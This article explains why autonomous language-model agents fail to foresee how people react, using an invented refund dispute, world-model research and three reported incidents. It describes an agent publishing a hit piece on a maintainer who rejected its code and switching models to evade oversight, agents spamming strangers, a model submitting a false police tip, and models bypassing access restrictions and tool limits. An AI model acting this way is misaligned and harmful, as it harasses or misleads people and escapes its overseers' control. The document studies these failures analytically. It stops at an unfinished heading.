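# How autonomous agents fail to anticipate the reactions of people and other agents

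## What does it mean for an agent to miss how others will react?

An autonomous agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little human direction. Many current agents run on a language model and browse websites, send email, edit code and place orders. Such an agent can correctly predict the direct effect of an action and still cause harm, because people, automated systems, markets or other agents respond to the action.

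The American sociologist Robert Merton took up this question in 1936, before software existed, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an essay on why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody planned. The causes he gave included ignorance, error, and what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which a person wants the immediate result so badly that they never consider the later ones. Merton also pointed out that a public prediction can defeat itself, because the people who hear it change what they do.

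### How an agent predicts before it acts

An agent repeatedly observes its situation, predicts the results of the available actions, chooses one and carries it out. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and people have policies in the same sense. Its world model is whatever it uses to predict the results of an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, writes this prediction as $\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$. The model $M$ takes the current state $s_t$ and a candidate action $a_t$ and returns a description of the next state, which might be a webpage, the output of a program or a person's reply. Many agents skip this prediction and go straight from observation to action.

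Agents that do predict usually propose several actions, simulate each with a world model and use a scoring rule to pick the best. WebDreamer, the web agent in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), does this after discarding irrelevant candidates, then executes the chosen action and repeats the process on the new page. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues instead let the agent decide at each step whether to take an action in the real environment or try it in a simulator that doesn't affect the real one. In their example, an agent locked in a room can try to break a metal door or crawl through a vent. It simulates both, finds the door too strong and takes the vent.

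Doors and vents behave the same whoever tries them. A simulation of them predicts first-order effects, which are the changes an action makes before anyone responds to it. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) presents a similar world model, trained to describe the important differences between one webpage and the next, such as an updated price. These predictions can stop an agent from buying the same non-refundable item twice, but they don't cover how the shop's staff will react, because the staff do not appear on the page.

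A reaction is a change in another party's behavior caused by the agent's action or by that party's expectations of the agent. A responder is any person, automated system, crowd, market, or other agent that can react. The definition of a reaction includes expectations because a party can react before the agent acts. According to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, UK public bodies are struggling with an "AI clog" of complaints. An office in that position might restrict its complaint form before a given agent has sent anything.

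### A refund that goes wrong

In an invented case, a customer cancels a hotel booking, and the travel site refuses to refund the $480. The customer tells an AI agent to recover the money. Over four days, the agent sends 40 messages to the site's support staff, files a chargeback (a request that the customer's bank reverse the card payment) and posts a public complaint accusing the site of theft. Travelers already use AI for disputes like this, and Couch-Friedman (2026) reports in *Using AI to write complaint letters?* that their efforts go badly wrong.

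Each step has the direct effect the agent predicted. The messages arrive and the case stays at the top of the queue. The bank opens a dispute and debits the site. The post goes up, and people read it.

By the tenth message, the support staff suspect they are dealing with a bot, or with someone gathering evidence for a legal case. After the post about theft, they refer the case to the site's lawyers, who tell them to stop replying. The chargeback triggers a fraud system, which freezes the customer's account and two unrelated bookings for next month.

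The freeze is realistic. The online game store Steam restricts accounts associated with a chargeback, and reversing the dispute may take up to 60 days, according to its help page *Payment Disputes and Chargebacks*. PlayStation suspends the account while it investigates, because a chargeback can indicate fraud or an account takeover. If the customer had no lawful reason for the chargeback, the suspension lasts until they repay the debt.

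The chargeback also undercuts the messages. *Dispute withdrawals*, Stripe's guide for merchants who use it to take card payments, says they cannot refund a disputed charge until the card issuer decides in their favor. If the merchant contests the dispute, the decision can take up to three months, and it may not come any faster if the customer changes their mind. So once the dispute was open, a manager at the travel site who read message 12 and decided to pay could not issue an ordinary refund.

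The agent's predictions were correct as far as they went, but they did not extend to how others would react. The agent could not have succeeded by going unnoticed, because it needed the staff or the bank to decide to give a refund, and it provoked other reactions as well.

### Four kinds of responder

The parties in the refund case differ in what they notice, how quickly they respond, and whether they will respond the same way to the same action next time.

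| Responder | What it notices | How fast it responds | Whether it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Tone, repetition, apparent motive, breaches of custom | Minutes to weeks | Yes, and they remember who was involved |
| Rule-based systems | Only the signals that their rules cover | Usually at once | Only when someone rewrites the rules |
| Crowds and markets | Whatever becomes public, such as a post or a price | Seconds in a market, hours or days for a public complaint | Yes, as members copy one another and new ones join |
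| Adaptive agents | Whatever bears on their goals, including patterns in the agent's behavior | Almost at once for software, longer for a firm | Yes, by changing their policy |

An individual's reaction is hard to predict because it depends heavily on who they are and their relationship to the person acting. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), which proposes a way to test language models on social norms, argues that a socially competent model must recognize when a norm is breached and also anticipate who will punish the breach, how, and in what kind of relationship. For example, a support worker may forgive a stranded traveler who sends five messages in an hour but resent a stranger who sends the same number from a template.

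The fraud system treats a courteous chargeback and a rude one the same way. This makes it the easiest responder to plan for if the agent's developers know its rule, because they can put that rule into the world model like any other fact about the environment.

The rule may not last, though. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter sense of "agent" than the everyday one, counting a system as an agent only if it would change its policy once its actions began to have different effects. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so by itself it is not an agent under this definition. The thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, a fraud filter may treat the hundredth chargeback exactly like the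 first until its operators see a wave of disputes from automated customers and tighten it.

A firm adapts without anyone rebuilding it. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a profit-maximizing firm would change its prices if it knew that its customers had become more or less sensitive to price. People adapt too, so the categories of individuals and adaptive agents overlap. Adaptive agents are listed separately because a firm or a software agent can change its policy toward everyone who behaves in a certain way, whereas one annoyed employee changes the outcome of one case.

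In game theory, the standard first guess at what an adapting party will do is its best response, the action that serves it best given what the others do. In the refund case, the best responses are unfriendly. The agent can write messages with almost no effort, so answering message 40 only invites message 41, and the staff do better to stop reading. The chargeback gives even a merchant who sympathizes with the customer good reason to fight. Stripe advises merchants to submit evidence even when the customer has promised to withdraw the dispute, because many card issuers treat silence as an admission of liability. A withdrawn dispute also still counts against the merchant's dispute rate with the card network.

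*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives the formal name "first mover rationality" to choosing an action on the assumption that others will then adapt to it. The first mover needs a list of the agents in its world and a belief about what each of them wants. It assumes that everything on the list will give its best response and that everything else will behave as before. Real people fit the best-response assumption only roughly. An exasperated manager, for example, may well spend more on lawyers than the $480 in dispute.

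### Telling a reaction from a hidden fact or bad luck

Many plans fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's reaction. A reaction caused the failure if the outcome would have been different had nobody noticed the action, or had nobody who noticed it cared. An automated system notices an action when it registers it, and cares when it has a rule that attaches some consequence to it. The travel site's freeze was a reaction, because the account would still be open if no system there had registered the chargeback. If the site had gone bankrupt the week before, the money would be out of reach whether or not anyone read the messages, and the agent's mistake would concern a hidden fact. If a server fault had deleted the customer's one good piece of evidence, that would be bad luck.

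Qian and colleagues describe a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke, and the wind blows loose papers into a spill and spreads the mess. The robot failed to foresee this consequence, but it was not a reaction, because wind cannot perceive what the robot did. Some cases involve both a hidden fact and a reaction. If the fraud system freezes accounts above a secret threshold, the threshold is a hidden fact, but the freeze is still a reaction because the system detected the agent's action and responded to it. The secrecy helps explain why the agent missed it.

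The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the mathematics behind this kind of test. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a firm that wants to know whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to estimate what the decision would achieve "unmediated by the competitor's reaction". Applied to the refund, let $x$ stand for sending 40 messages, $x^*$ for sending one, $Y$ for how well the customer ends up and $Z$ for how the staff behave. The total effect of the extra messages is

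$$E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*}).$$

What Pearl calls the natural direct effect is

$$E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*}),$$

where the agent sends all 40 messages but the staff behave as they would have after one. Subtracting this from the total effect leaves $E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}})$, the part that depends on the staff's having changed their behavior.

The comparison is with what the staff would have done anyway, which may be quite different from doing nothing. If they would have paid the $480 refund on the sixth day, after a routine review, then the 40 messages cost the customer that money, and an investigator who assumed the staff would have done nothing would miss the loss. Pearl also shows that ordinary experiments generally cannot estimate such quantities, because that would mean observing the same people both with and without the action. For a single incident, an investigator has to judge from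 logs and from what the people involved say they would have done.

### Three ways to fail

When a reaction caused the harm, the agent may have failed to predict it, predicted it wrongly, or predicted it correctly without the prediction affecting its choice.

An agent makes no prediction about how people will react when its world model covers pages, files and payments but not the people behind them. Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained models predicted the next state about 99% of the time in structured text environments, but that result doesn't show whether a model can predict people's reactions, such as a support desk calling its lawyers. *Social World Models* (2025) tries to fill this gap with a simulation step that also predicts how others might interpret an action. Even an agent with a good simulator may not use it. Qian and colleagues tested nine models that process both images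 and text, and some called the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Within OpenAI's GPT series, the larger models called it less often than the smaller ones. All nine models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

In the refund case, the agent might wrongly predict that if it keeps asking, the staff will give in and pay by message 20. It could easily learn to expect this in training, where a language model often plays the human. Li and colleagues report that agents' success rate dropped sharply when researchers replaced a general-purpose model in that role with one trained on 384,000 real conversations. The general-purpose model had been too cooperative. An agent that has practiced only with cooperative simulated people has had little chance to learn when real people will refuse.

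In the remaining kind of failure, the agent predicts the freeze but doesn't consider it when deciding to file the chargeback. Filing after weighing the prediction can be reasonable, for instance if the customer never plans to use the site again. Qian and colleagues gave models a simulator that exactly copied the environment in game and robot tasks, so its forecasts were accurate. Most of the models still did worse on average with the simulator than without it, and in some cases they overrode its forecasts with their own overconfident reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in a task of choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. The model identified the right option in 89% of its written rationales but often failed to choose it.

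Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for the same gap inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, a language model, move through a small text maze with a key and a locked door. They used its internal activations to estimate where it represented itself as being, and its moves to estimate which positions it favored. They then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move by those estimates. Reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it: the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway. The averages deserve some caution because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves on new positions, even after reasoning. The experiments make it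 plausible that an agent could foresee an angry reply and carry on, but they did not test this, since the maze contained no one who could react.

These failures need different fixes. An agent that never considered the fraud system needs a world model that includes the people and systems that respond to its actions, and one that expected the staff to give in needs better evidence about people. More accurate forecasts would do little for an agent that foresaw the freeze and ignored it. The agent's written reasoning can help identify which failure happened, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the action. The agent may have represented the risk even if the log never mentions the fraud system, and a line predicting the freeze does not prove that the agent weighed it.

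## Which actions by language-model agents have provoked people?

The reader knows what the agent predicted in the invented refund case, but an investigator has to infer a real agent's predictions from its posts, any surviving logs and the accounts of the people who ran it, some of whom want to avoid blame. Three incidents between December 2025 and July 2026 left enough evidence to attempt this.

### A blog post about the maintainer who said no

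In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. It made the proposal on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and suggest changes to one another's projects. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work unattended through its own accounts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) recounts in the link post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with "Judge the code, not the coder" and a link to an article it had written about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping".

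The proposal never had much chance. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the affair, that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the load on its volunteers. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to make the change himself, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worthwhile. The agent was therefore fighting over code that the project would have turned down from anyone, but this was a fact hidden from the agent rather than a reaction it failed to anticipate.

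Shambaugh saw at once that an AI agent had written the roughly 1,100-word article, and he spent hours that day on a public reply. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article and readers had not seen his account or the full discussion. According to a reader's comment under Shambaugh's third post, other people filled the agent's GitHub pages with attempts to hijack it and with a string of text that makes Claude models refuse to continue. The agent published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

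The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to the account Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, then mostly left it alone. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and after hearing that it was badly received, told the agent only to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared. It also switched among models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

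Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cites the activity record, which shows the account working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the article eight hours in. The research and writing were also too fast for a person. The operator's statement has curly apostrophes, as a word processor would produce, while the agent's articles have straight ones. But the operator is unverifiable and could have sent instructions at any point in those 59 hours, and no logs have been released beyond what GitHub shows. He bases the 5% partly on a study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh was the target of the article, but he presents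 the evidence against his favored explanation as fully as the evidence for it.

Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to exploit a reaction with its article, rather than failing to foresee one. He describes an attempt to bully code into a project by damaging the reputation of the person guarding it. The text supports him, because an article that names a maintainer, accuses him of prejudice and appears under his own decision has little use unless somebody reacts to it. If the agent made a forecast, it was roughly that shame would make Shambaugh give way. He didn't, though someone else might have. By his own account he was unusually well prepared, having experimented with such agents and already removed his personal details from data brokers' files.

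The agent may not have made any forecast, though. OpenClaw agents read a personality file each time they start, and the operator published this agent's file. It included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down when it was right. The only firm limits were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. A model playing that character could write an indignant article because the character would, without estimating what the article would achieve. Shambaugh similarly guessed that the file was "primed for drama" and the agent acted it out. It isn't clear how much of the file the operator wrote, since OpenClaw agents can edit their own files.

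Either way, the article put pressure on people, and readers saw it that way. We can't tell from the public record whether the agent planned this, but the quick apology and the lack of further attacks are weak evidence against a deliberate campaign.

### Thank-you emails that nobody had asked for

In the AI Village case, nobody meant to pressure anyone. AI Village is a project of the nonprofit Sage that gives a group of agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal, and publishes what they do. On December 22, 2025, the organizers told ten agents to spend the week performing as many acts of kindness, "and as wonderful", as they could. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organizers' page on the episode, reproduces the instruction. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, so the agents' goal was to get a particular reaction.

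The agents mostly sent email. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 thanked 11 software developers and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 messages. The running total of "verified" acts was 118 by Christmas Eve and 157 a day later. An act counted as verified if the mail program had shown a "Message sent" notice and the message was in the Sent folder. According to the organizers' page, the agents sent hundreds of emails that week. The daily figures are approximate, because the page's narrative is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The page mentions one clearly warm reply, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business.

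One message went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. Willison (2025) recovered the agent's log in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email. About six minutes later, it had written and sent six paragraphs of praise, checked that the Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, and begun looking for its next recipient.

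In an obscene post on the social network Bluesky, Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the AI industry's spending and environmental damage, and to its machines thanking him for striving for simpler software. He didn't complain about the letter's wording or accuracy, so a better-written letter from the same sender would probably have angered him just as much.

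Two other well-known programmers also complained. Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." AI Digest records both complaints but leaves out Pike's, which was the angriest. An agent that learned about reactions only from its inbox would have missed Pike's complaint.

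On December 26, the organizers barred the agents from emailing anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, but within 40 minutes the organizers banned those too, along with comments on GitHub. The agents spent the rest of the week writing a guide to kindness based on consent and building a website where people could ask for help.

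The reaction surprised the organizers as well. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, told Willison that it was "more negative than we would have predicted". In November, the project's Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors, and many never arrived because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Binksmith told Willison that the organizers probably should have changed the instructions then. He also defended the experiment, and Hawking quotes him in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* as saying that it is valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. Willison objected to letting agents contact strangers without a person reviewing the message first.

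The log of the Pike email covers his address, his achievements and the state of the Send button, but contains no guess about how he would react. Another agent, GPT-5.2, wrote to a nonprofit that teaches research computing and told its staff that no reply was needed. That may have been considerate, or only a stock phrase, but the act could have counted only if they replied.

The agents had the relevant knowledge, since they explained the problem well once they saw the complaints. GPT-5.1 wrote that "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile." Most likely, nothing prompted them to use this knowledge before sending the emails, and they focused on delivery, a first-order effect, because appreciation was harder to measure. They may instead have wrongly predicted gratitude, but this seems less likely because they kept sending emails despite several days of near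 silence, which should have made them doubt that prediction.

### A false lead in a murder case

At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Anthropic, which makes the model, was running an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's description of the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The test's rules forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

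In the tip, a supposed witness recalled "someone matching the description" on a street named on the page. According to Anthropic, the model seems to have been producing only example content. The tip's details fit this explanation. The page contained no description, and the model left the name and contact fields blank even though the tip asked police to get in touch. A person planning to deceive the police would have considered how officers would react to the tip, but the model appears to have just filled in the form with plausible text.

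A spam filter caught the email announcing the tip. Police say that no person reviewed it and that it never reached the center that vets leads. Anthropic found the submission in its own records on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By then 81 days had passed. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It said its own safeguards had limited the damage, but that this did not make it any less serious that an AI system had posed as someone with knowledge of a killing. The department also reminded technology companies that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

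Much of this anger was at Anthropic's conduct rather than the model's. The company says it informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review. Novaknown notes that the company had shut the test down nine days earlier, on the day it found the tip. The agent could not have forecast that delay, which people decided on.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups the tip with three other kinds of behavior: running commands on a server through a software flaw, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching webpages. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified each government agency involved. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until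 it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted by Bot Mutiny.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. That explanation fits the fee and the link shorteners better than the police tip, where Claude faced no obstacle. In another reported error, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but it sometimes submitted them because it expected one more confirmation page. Its world model was wrong about how the website worked, not about how anyone would react. In the Philadelphia case, the website worked as expected, but Claude had not accounted for the people who read what is submitted there.

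The impact was small because the filter happened to catch the email. If the tip had got through, an investigator might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist. An agent with the same policy would send the same tip to a police force with a worse filter.

### Reactions that fall on other people

In the cases so far, people mostly reacted to a particular agent or the company behind it, but some reactions cover a whole class of agents, including ones that have done nothing wrong. Matplotlib already required a human in the loop when MJ Rathbun tried to contribute, because its maintainers expected AI contributions to take up too much of volunteers' time. MJ Rathbun blamed the rejection of its contribution on Shambaugh's prejudice, though it had more to do with the project's rules.

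People can also lose out through rules they did nothing to bring about. In early 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Worthless AI-written reports had been taking up their time. The decision removed the reward for everyone, including researchers who had found real flaws by hand. Much of the AI-written material was chatbot output that people had pasted in, so the case is weak evidence about autonomous agents, but it does show how a small team may respond to a flood of low-effort submissions.

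People can also blame the wrong party. Anthropic had no part in the AI Village experiment, but the emails bore the name "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw several comments from people outraged that Anthropic would email strangers in this way.

When the technology site Ars Technica covered the matplotlib affair, its article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI systems from copying its pages, and he guesses that a reporter asked a chatbot to fetch quotes and that the chatbot made some up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes, but did not say that the block was the cause.

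An agent that considers only the response to its own action will miss reactions like these. A thousand unwanted code changes may well lead a project to ban AI contributions, even though each one hardly affects the decision. Many agents run on the same few models and have similar instructions, so it makes more sense for an agent to ask what maintainers would do if every agent in its position acted the same way.

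Readers of Shambaugh's blog soon proposed countermeasures. One suggested charging agents $100 in bitcoin for each proposed change, in the hope that many people would then find OpenClaw agents too risky to run. Another wondered whether a determined agent would then extort the money from random people. Shambaugh wants ways to identify AI agents and trace them to their owners, and he wants operators to be liable for what their agents do.

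### How far three incidents can be trusted

The Philadelphia tip is the clearest case of an agent failing to predict a reaction at all, because an agent that had considered the reader probably wouldn't have left the contact fields blank. The AI Village emails are probably another case. MJ Rathbun's article is the best candidate for a wrong prediction, if the agent made a prediction and made it on its own. Shambaugh thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the operator directed the attack, in which case the operator, rather than the agent, misjudged how Shambaugh would react.

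None of the incidents clearly shows an agent foreseeing anger and going ahead, but that could easily be because the records are incomplete. Proving it would take a log entry from before the action in which the agent predicted the anger, and no one has released MJ Rathbun's private logs. An agent with orders not to stand down might have expected Shambaugh to be angry and published anyway.

Three incidents are also weak evidence of how often agents provoke people. These became news because the people affected were prominent, could write well about their experience, or were investigating murders. The AI Village agents sent hundreds of emails, and the published accounts name three people who complained. Most of the other recipients may have been mildly annoyed or pleased, or may never have opened the message. The Philadelphia tip came to light only because Anthropic had begun rereading old test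 records in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and reaching the supposedly lower-risk ones last. Similar submissions may be in other spam folders. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the AI Village and Philadelphia cases, and might behave differently.

The same sort of action can get a much milder response. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier reports receiving two unsolicited emails from AI agents in one month. He found them "vaguely coherent" and joked that plenty of humans write to him in the same way. One agent wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Pike and Schneier are both eminent figures in computing who received uninvited email from an agent, yet predicting either man's reaction from the other's would have been badly wrong.

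People set up every one of these agents and gave at least two of them lists of forbidden acts. The agent that wrote to Schneier was told not to use its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was told not to log in or buy anything. Such lists are easy to write and check, but an agent can obey every item and still outrage the person it contacts. Only the AI Village organizers made success depend on what the recipient thought, and their agents measured it by the number of messages they sent.

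## Why does a model of a passive world get reactions wrong?

An agent that predicts only whether its email will arrive is using a single-agent model, a world model that treats everyone else as part of a fixed environment. Such a model can still learn how people usually react. If past customers who complained usually got a refund, a model trained on their records will predict a refund after a complaint, much as it predicts that a page will load after a click. The prediction becomes unreliable once the agent uses it to justify doing something those customers never did.

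### Two predictions rolled into one

Let $s$ be the current situation, $a$ the agent's action and $s'$ the situation that follows. A single-agent model learns the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. If other parties also act before $s'$ comes about, and $b$ stands for what they do, then

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b P(b \mid s, a)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The first factor is the other parties' policy, or how often they choose each $b$ after the agent does $a$. A response model is the part of a world model that predicts this factor. The second factor is the mechanics of the situation. For example, once a supplier has accepted an offer, the buyer gets the goods at that price. A single-agent model has no response model and learns only the total.

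That total stays correct only while the others keep the policies they had when someone collected the data. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for those policies and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ for the ones the agent actually meets. If the mechanics haven't changed, the model's prediction is off by

$$\sum_b \left[\pi_{\text{new}}(b \mid s, a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(b \mid s, a)\right] P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

More of the old data won't shrink this error, because a bigger sample only gives a more precise estimate of $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

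*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) identifies the same factor as unstable when several agents learn side by side. In that paper, all the agents move at once, so the others' actions depend on the situation but not on the agent's current move. Here, $b$ depends on $a$ because a supplier sees an offer before answering it.

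Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards, call this problem nonstationarity. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates it with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If a player favors paper, the opponent learns to play scissors, and the player then has to change too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected reward can therefore fall even though its own policy and the rules of the environment have not changed.

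According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that learn as if their environment were fixed can perform well enough in practice, although in theory they may never settle on a good policy. Foerster and colleagues suggest that these agents can cope by gradually tracking the others as they change. An agent does much worse if it keeps relearning from a store of old experience, and a world model trained once on last year's logs has a similar problem.

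One of Foerster and colleagues' remedies weights each old record according to how likely the other agents would be to act the same way now. They could calculate the weights because they had trained every agent in the game and knew all the policies at every stage. A company's purchasing agent doesn't have that access to its suppliers' policies.

### Ten low offers

Suppose such an agent has logs in which buyers rarely made low offers and suppliers accepted 60% of them. Each accepted offer was worth 100, so a low offer was worth 60 on average. The agent plans to make ten low offers in a row to one supplier and predicts a gain of 600.

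Now suppose the supplier's chance of accepting falls by 30% after each offer, from 60% to 42%, then to about 29%, and so on. By the tenth offer it is 2.4%. The expected gain is

$$60 \times (1 + 0.7 + 0.7^2 + \dots + 0.7^9) = 60 \times \frac{1 - 0.7^{10}}{1 - 0.7} \approx 194.$$

The agent was right about the first offer, but its estimate for the whole plan was off by a factor of three. The first three offers bring in about 131 of the total of 194. The other seven add only 63, and they could easily lose more than that if the supplier becomes slower to fill ordinary orders.

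Testing the model on logs that weren't used to train it would not have exposed the mistake. Low offers are rare in those logs too, so the 60% figure would have fit that data well.

### The suppliers change because the buyer has

The economist Robert Lucas made the classic version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), about the statistical models economists used to compare government policies. Those models contain numbers that describe behavior, such as how much of an extra dollar of income people spend. Economists estimated these numbers, which Lucas writes as $\theta$, from past data and held them fixed while simulating a new policy. But $\theta$ summarizes people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. Behavior therefore changes when the government's rule, $\lambda$, changes, so the models should treat $\theta$ as a function of the rule,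 $\theta(\lambda)$.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated each credit as permanent, but a government fighting a recession wants firms to see it as temporary so that they buy sooner. Firms that expect the credit to end bring purchases forward, and firms that expect it to return hold off while it is gone. Lucas calculated that if the credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, switching it on raises investment by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. In the most extreme case, the ratio is about 7. He meant these as rough figures and thought realistic delays in investment would lower the 4.5 somewhat. Here the reaction strengthened the policy, so a model that leaves out reactions can underestimate a policy's effect as well as overestimate it.

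Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record, which forecasters maintained by regularly adjusting their equations to fit recent errors. But he argued that this record is no evidence about what a different policy would do. Similarly, a world model's near-perfect predictions of last month's logs are no evidence about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

A supplier might take an occasional low offer as a sign that the buyer is in temporary difficulty, and accepting it costs little. If the buyer bids low every time, accepting encourages more low bids, so the supplier does better to refuse. The 60% figure reflects how suppliers treat buyers who rarely bid low, so it no longer applies to the agent after a few low offers.

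Lucas thought that people's responses to a stable, announced rule that they understand may be predictable from past data, but that their responses to improvised measures probably aren't. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell them what they plan to do. A purchasing agent could apply this by telling suppliers that it will make one low offer each quarter. Suppliers might not like the rule, but they would have less to guess about, and the agent could predict their answers more easily.

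### Why the earlier buyers bid low

The forecast could fail on the very first offer, before any supplier has adapted. Suppose that suppliers with surplus stock accept 80% of low offers and the rest accept 20%. The buyers in the logs often heard about surpluses through the trade, and they made two thirds of their low offers to suppliers who had one. The logged acceptance rate is then

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 80\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 20\% = 60\%.$$

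If only a quarter of suppliers have a surplus at any time, an agent that bids low to suppliers at random will find that

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 80\% + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 20\% = 35\%$$

of them accept. No supplier has changed its policy. The logs recorded an association between low offers and acceptance, and part of it came from the buyers' knowledge of who would say yes. In Pearl's notation for interventions, the agent learned $P(\text{accept} \mid \text{low offer})$ and needed $P(\text{accept} \mid do(\text{low offer}))$, the acceptance rate when it makes the offer for reasons of its own.

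Records of refund disputes could mislead an agent in the same way. If the customers who send the most messages also tend to have the strongest claims, persistence will look more effective than it is.

Other people's hidden motives make this kind of error likely. Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaMind* that when several parties act on one another, an observed change can fit several explanations of who caused it. They warn of severe confounding when a model learns only from one agent's point of view. The purchasing agent could avoid the error by recording which suppliers have a surplus, or by making some low offers at random and seeing how suppliers respond.

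### Offers that nobody had made

Even a randomized trial of single offers would provide little evidence about the tenth offer in a row if no buyer had ever made ten. The supplier may always have had a rule, such as breaking off talks after the fourth low bid, that no earlier buyer triggered. Its policy wouldn't have changed, and no hidden surplus would have distorted the logs, but the model would have no data on that part of the policy and would treat the tenth offer like the first.

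The failure to anticipate the account freeze in the refund case could have been of this kind. A travel site may have applied the same fraud rule consistently for years without it appearing in the records of customers who never filed a chargeback.

Planning makes the gap worse because an agent looks for high-scoring actions, and a single-agent model scores repetition far too highly. Each step then takes the agent further from the situations in the data. *MetaMind* describes this as a distribution shift that the agent's own behavior creates, with errors that compound over long plans.

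An agent can learn how others react through cautious trials, such as making two or three low offers to a few suppliers and stopping to look at the results. The agent loses some goodwill this way. Retraining on the new logs also helps, although those logs include the effects of the agent's earlier choices.

### What gets left out of text

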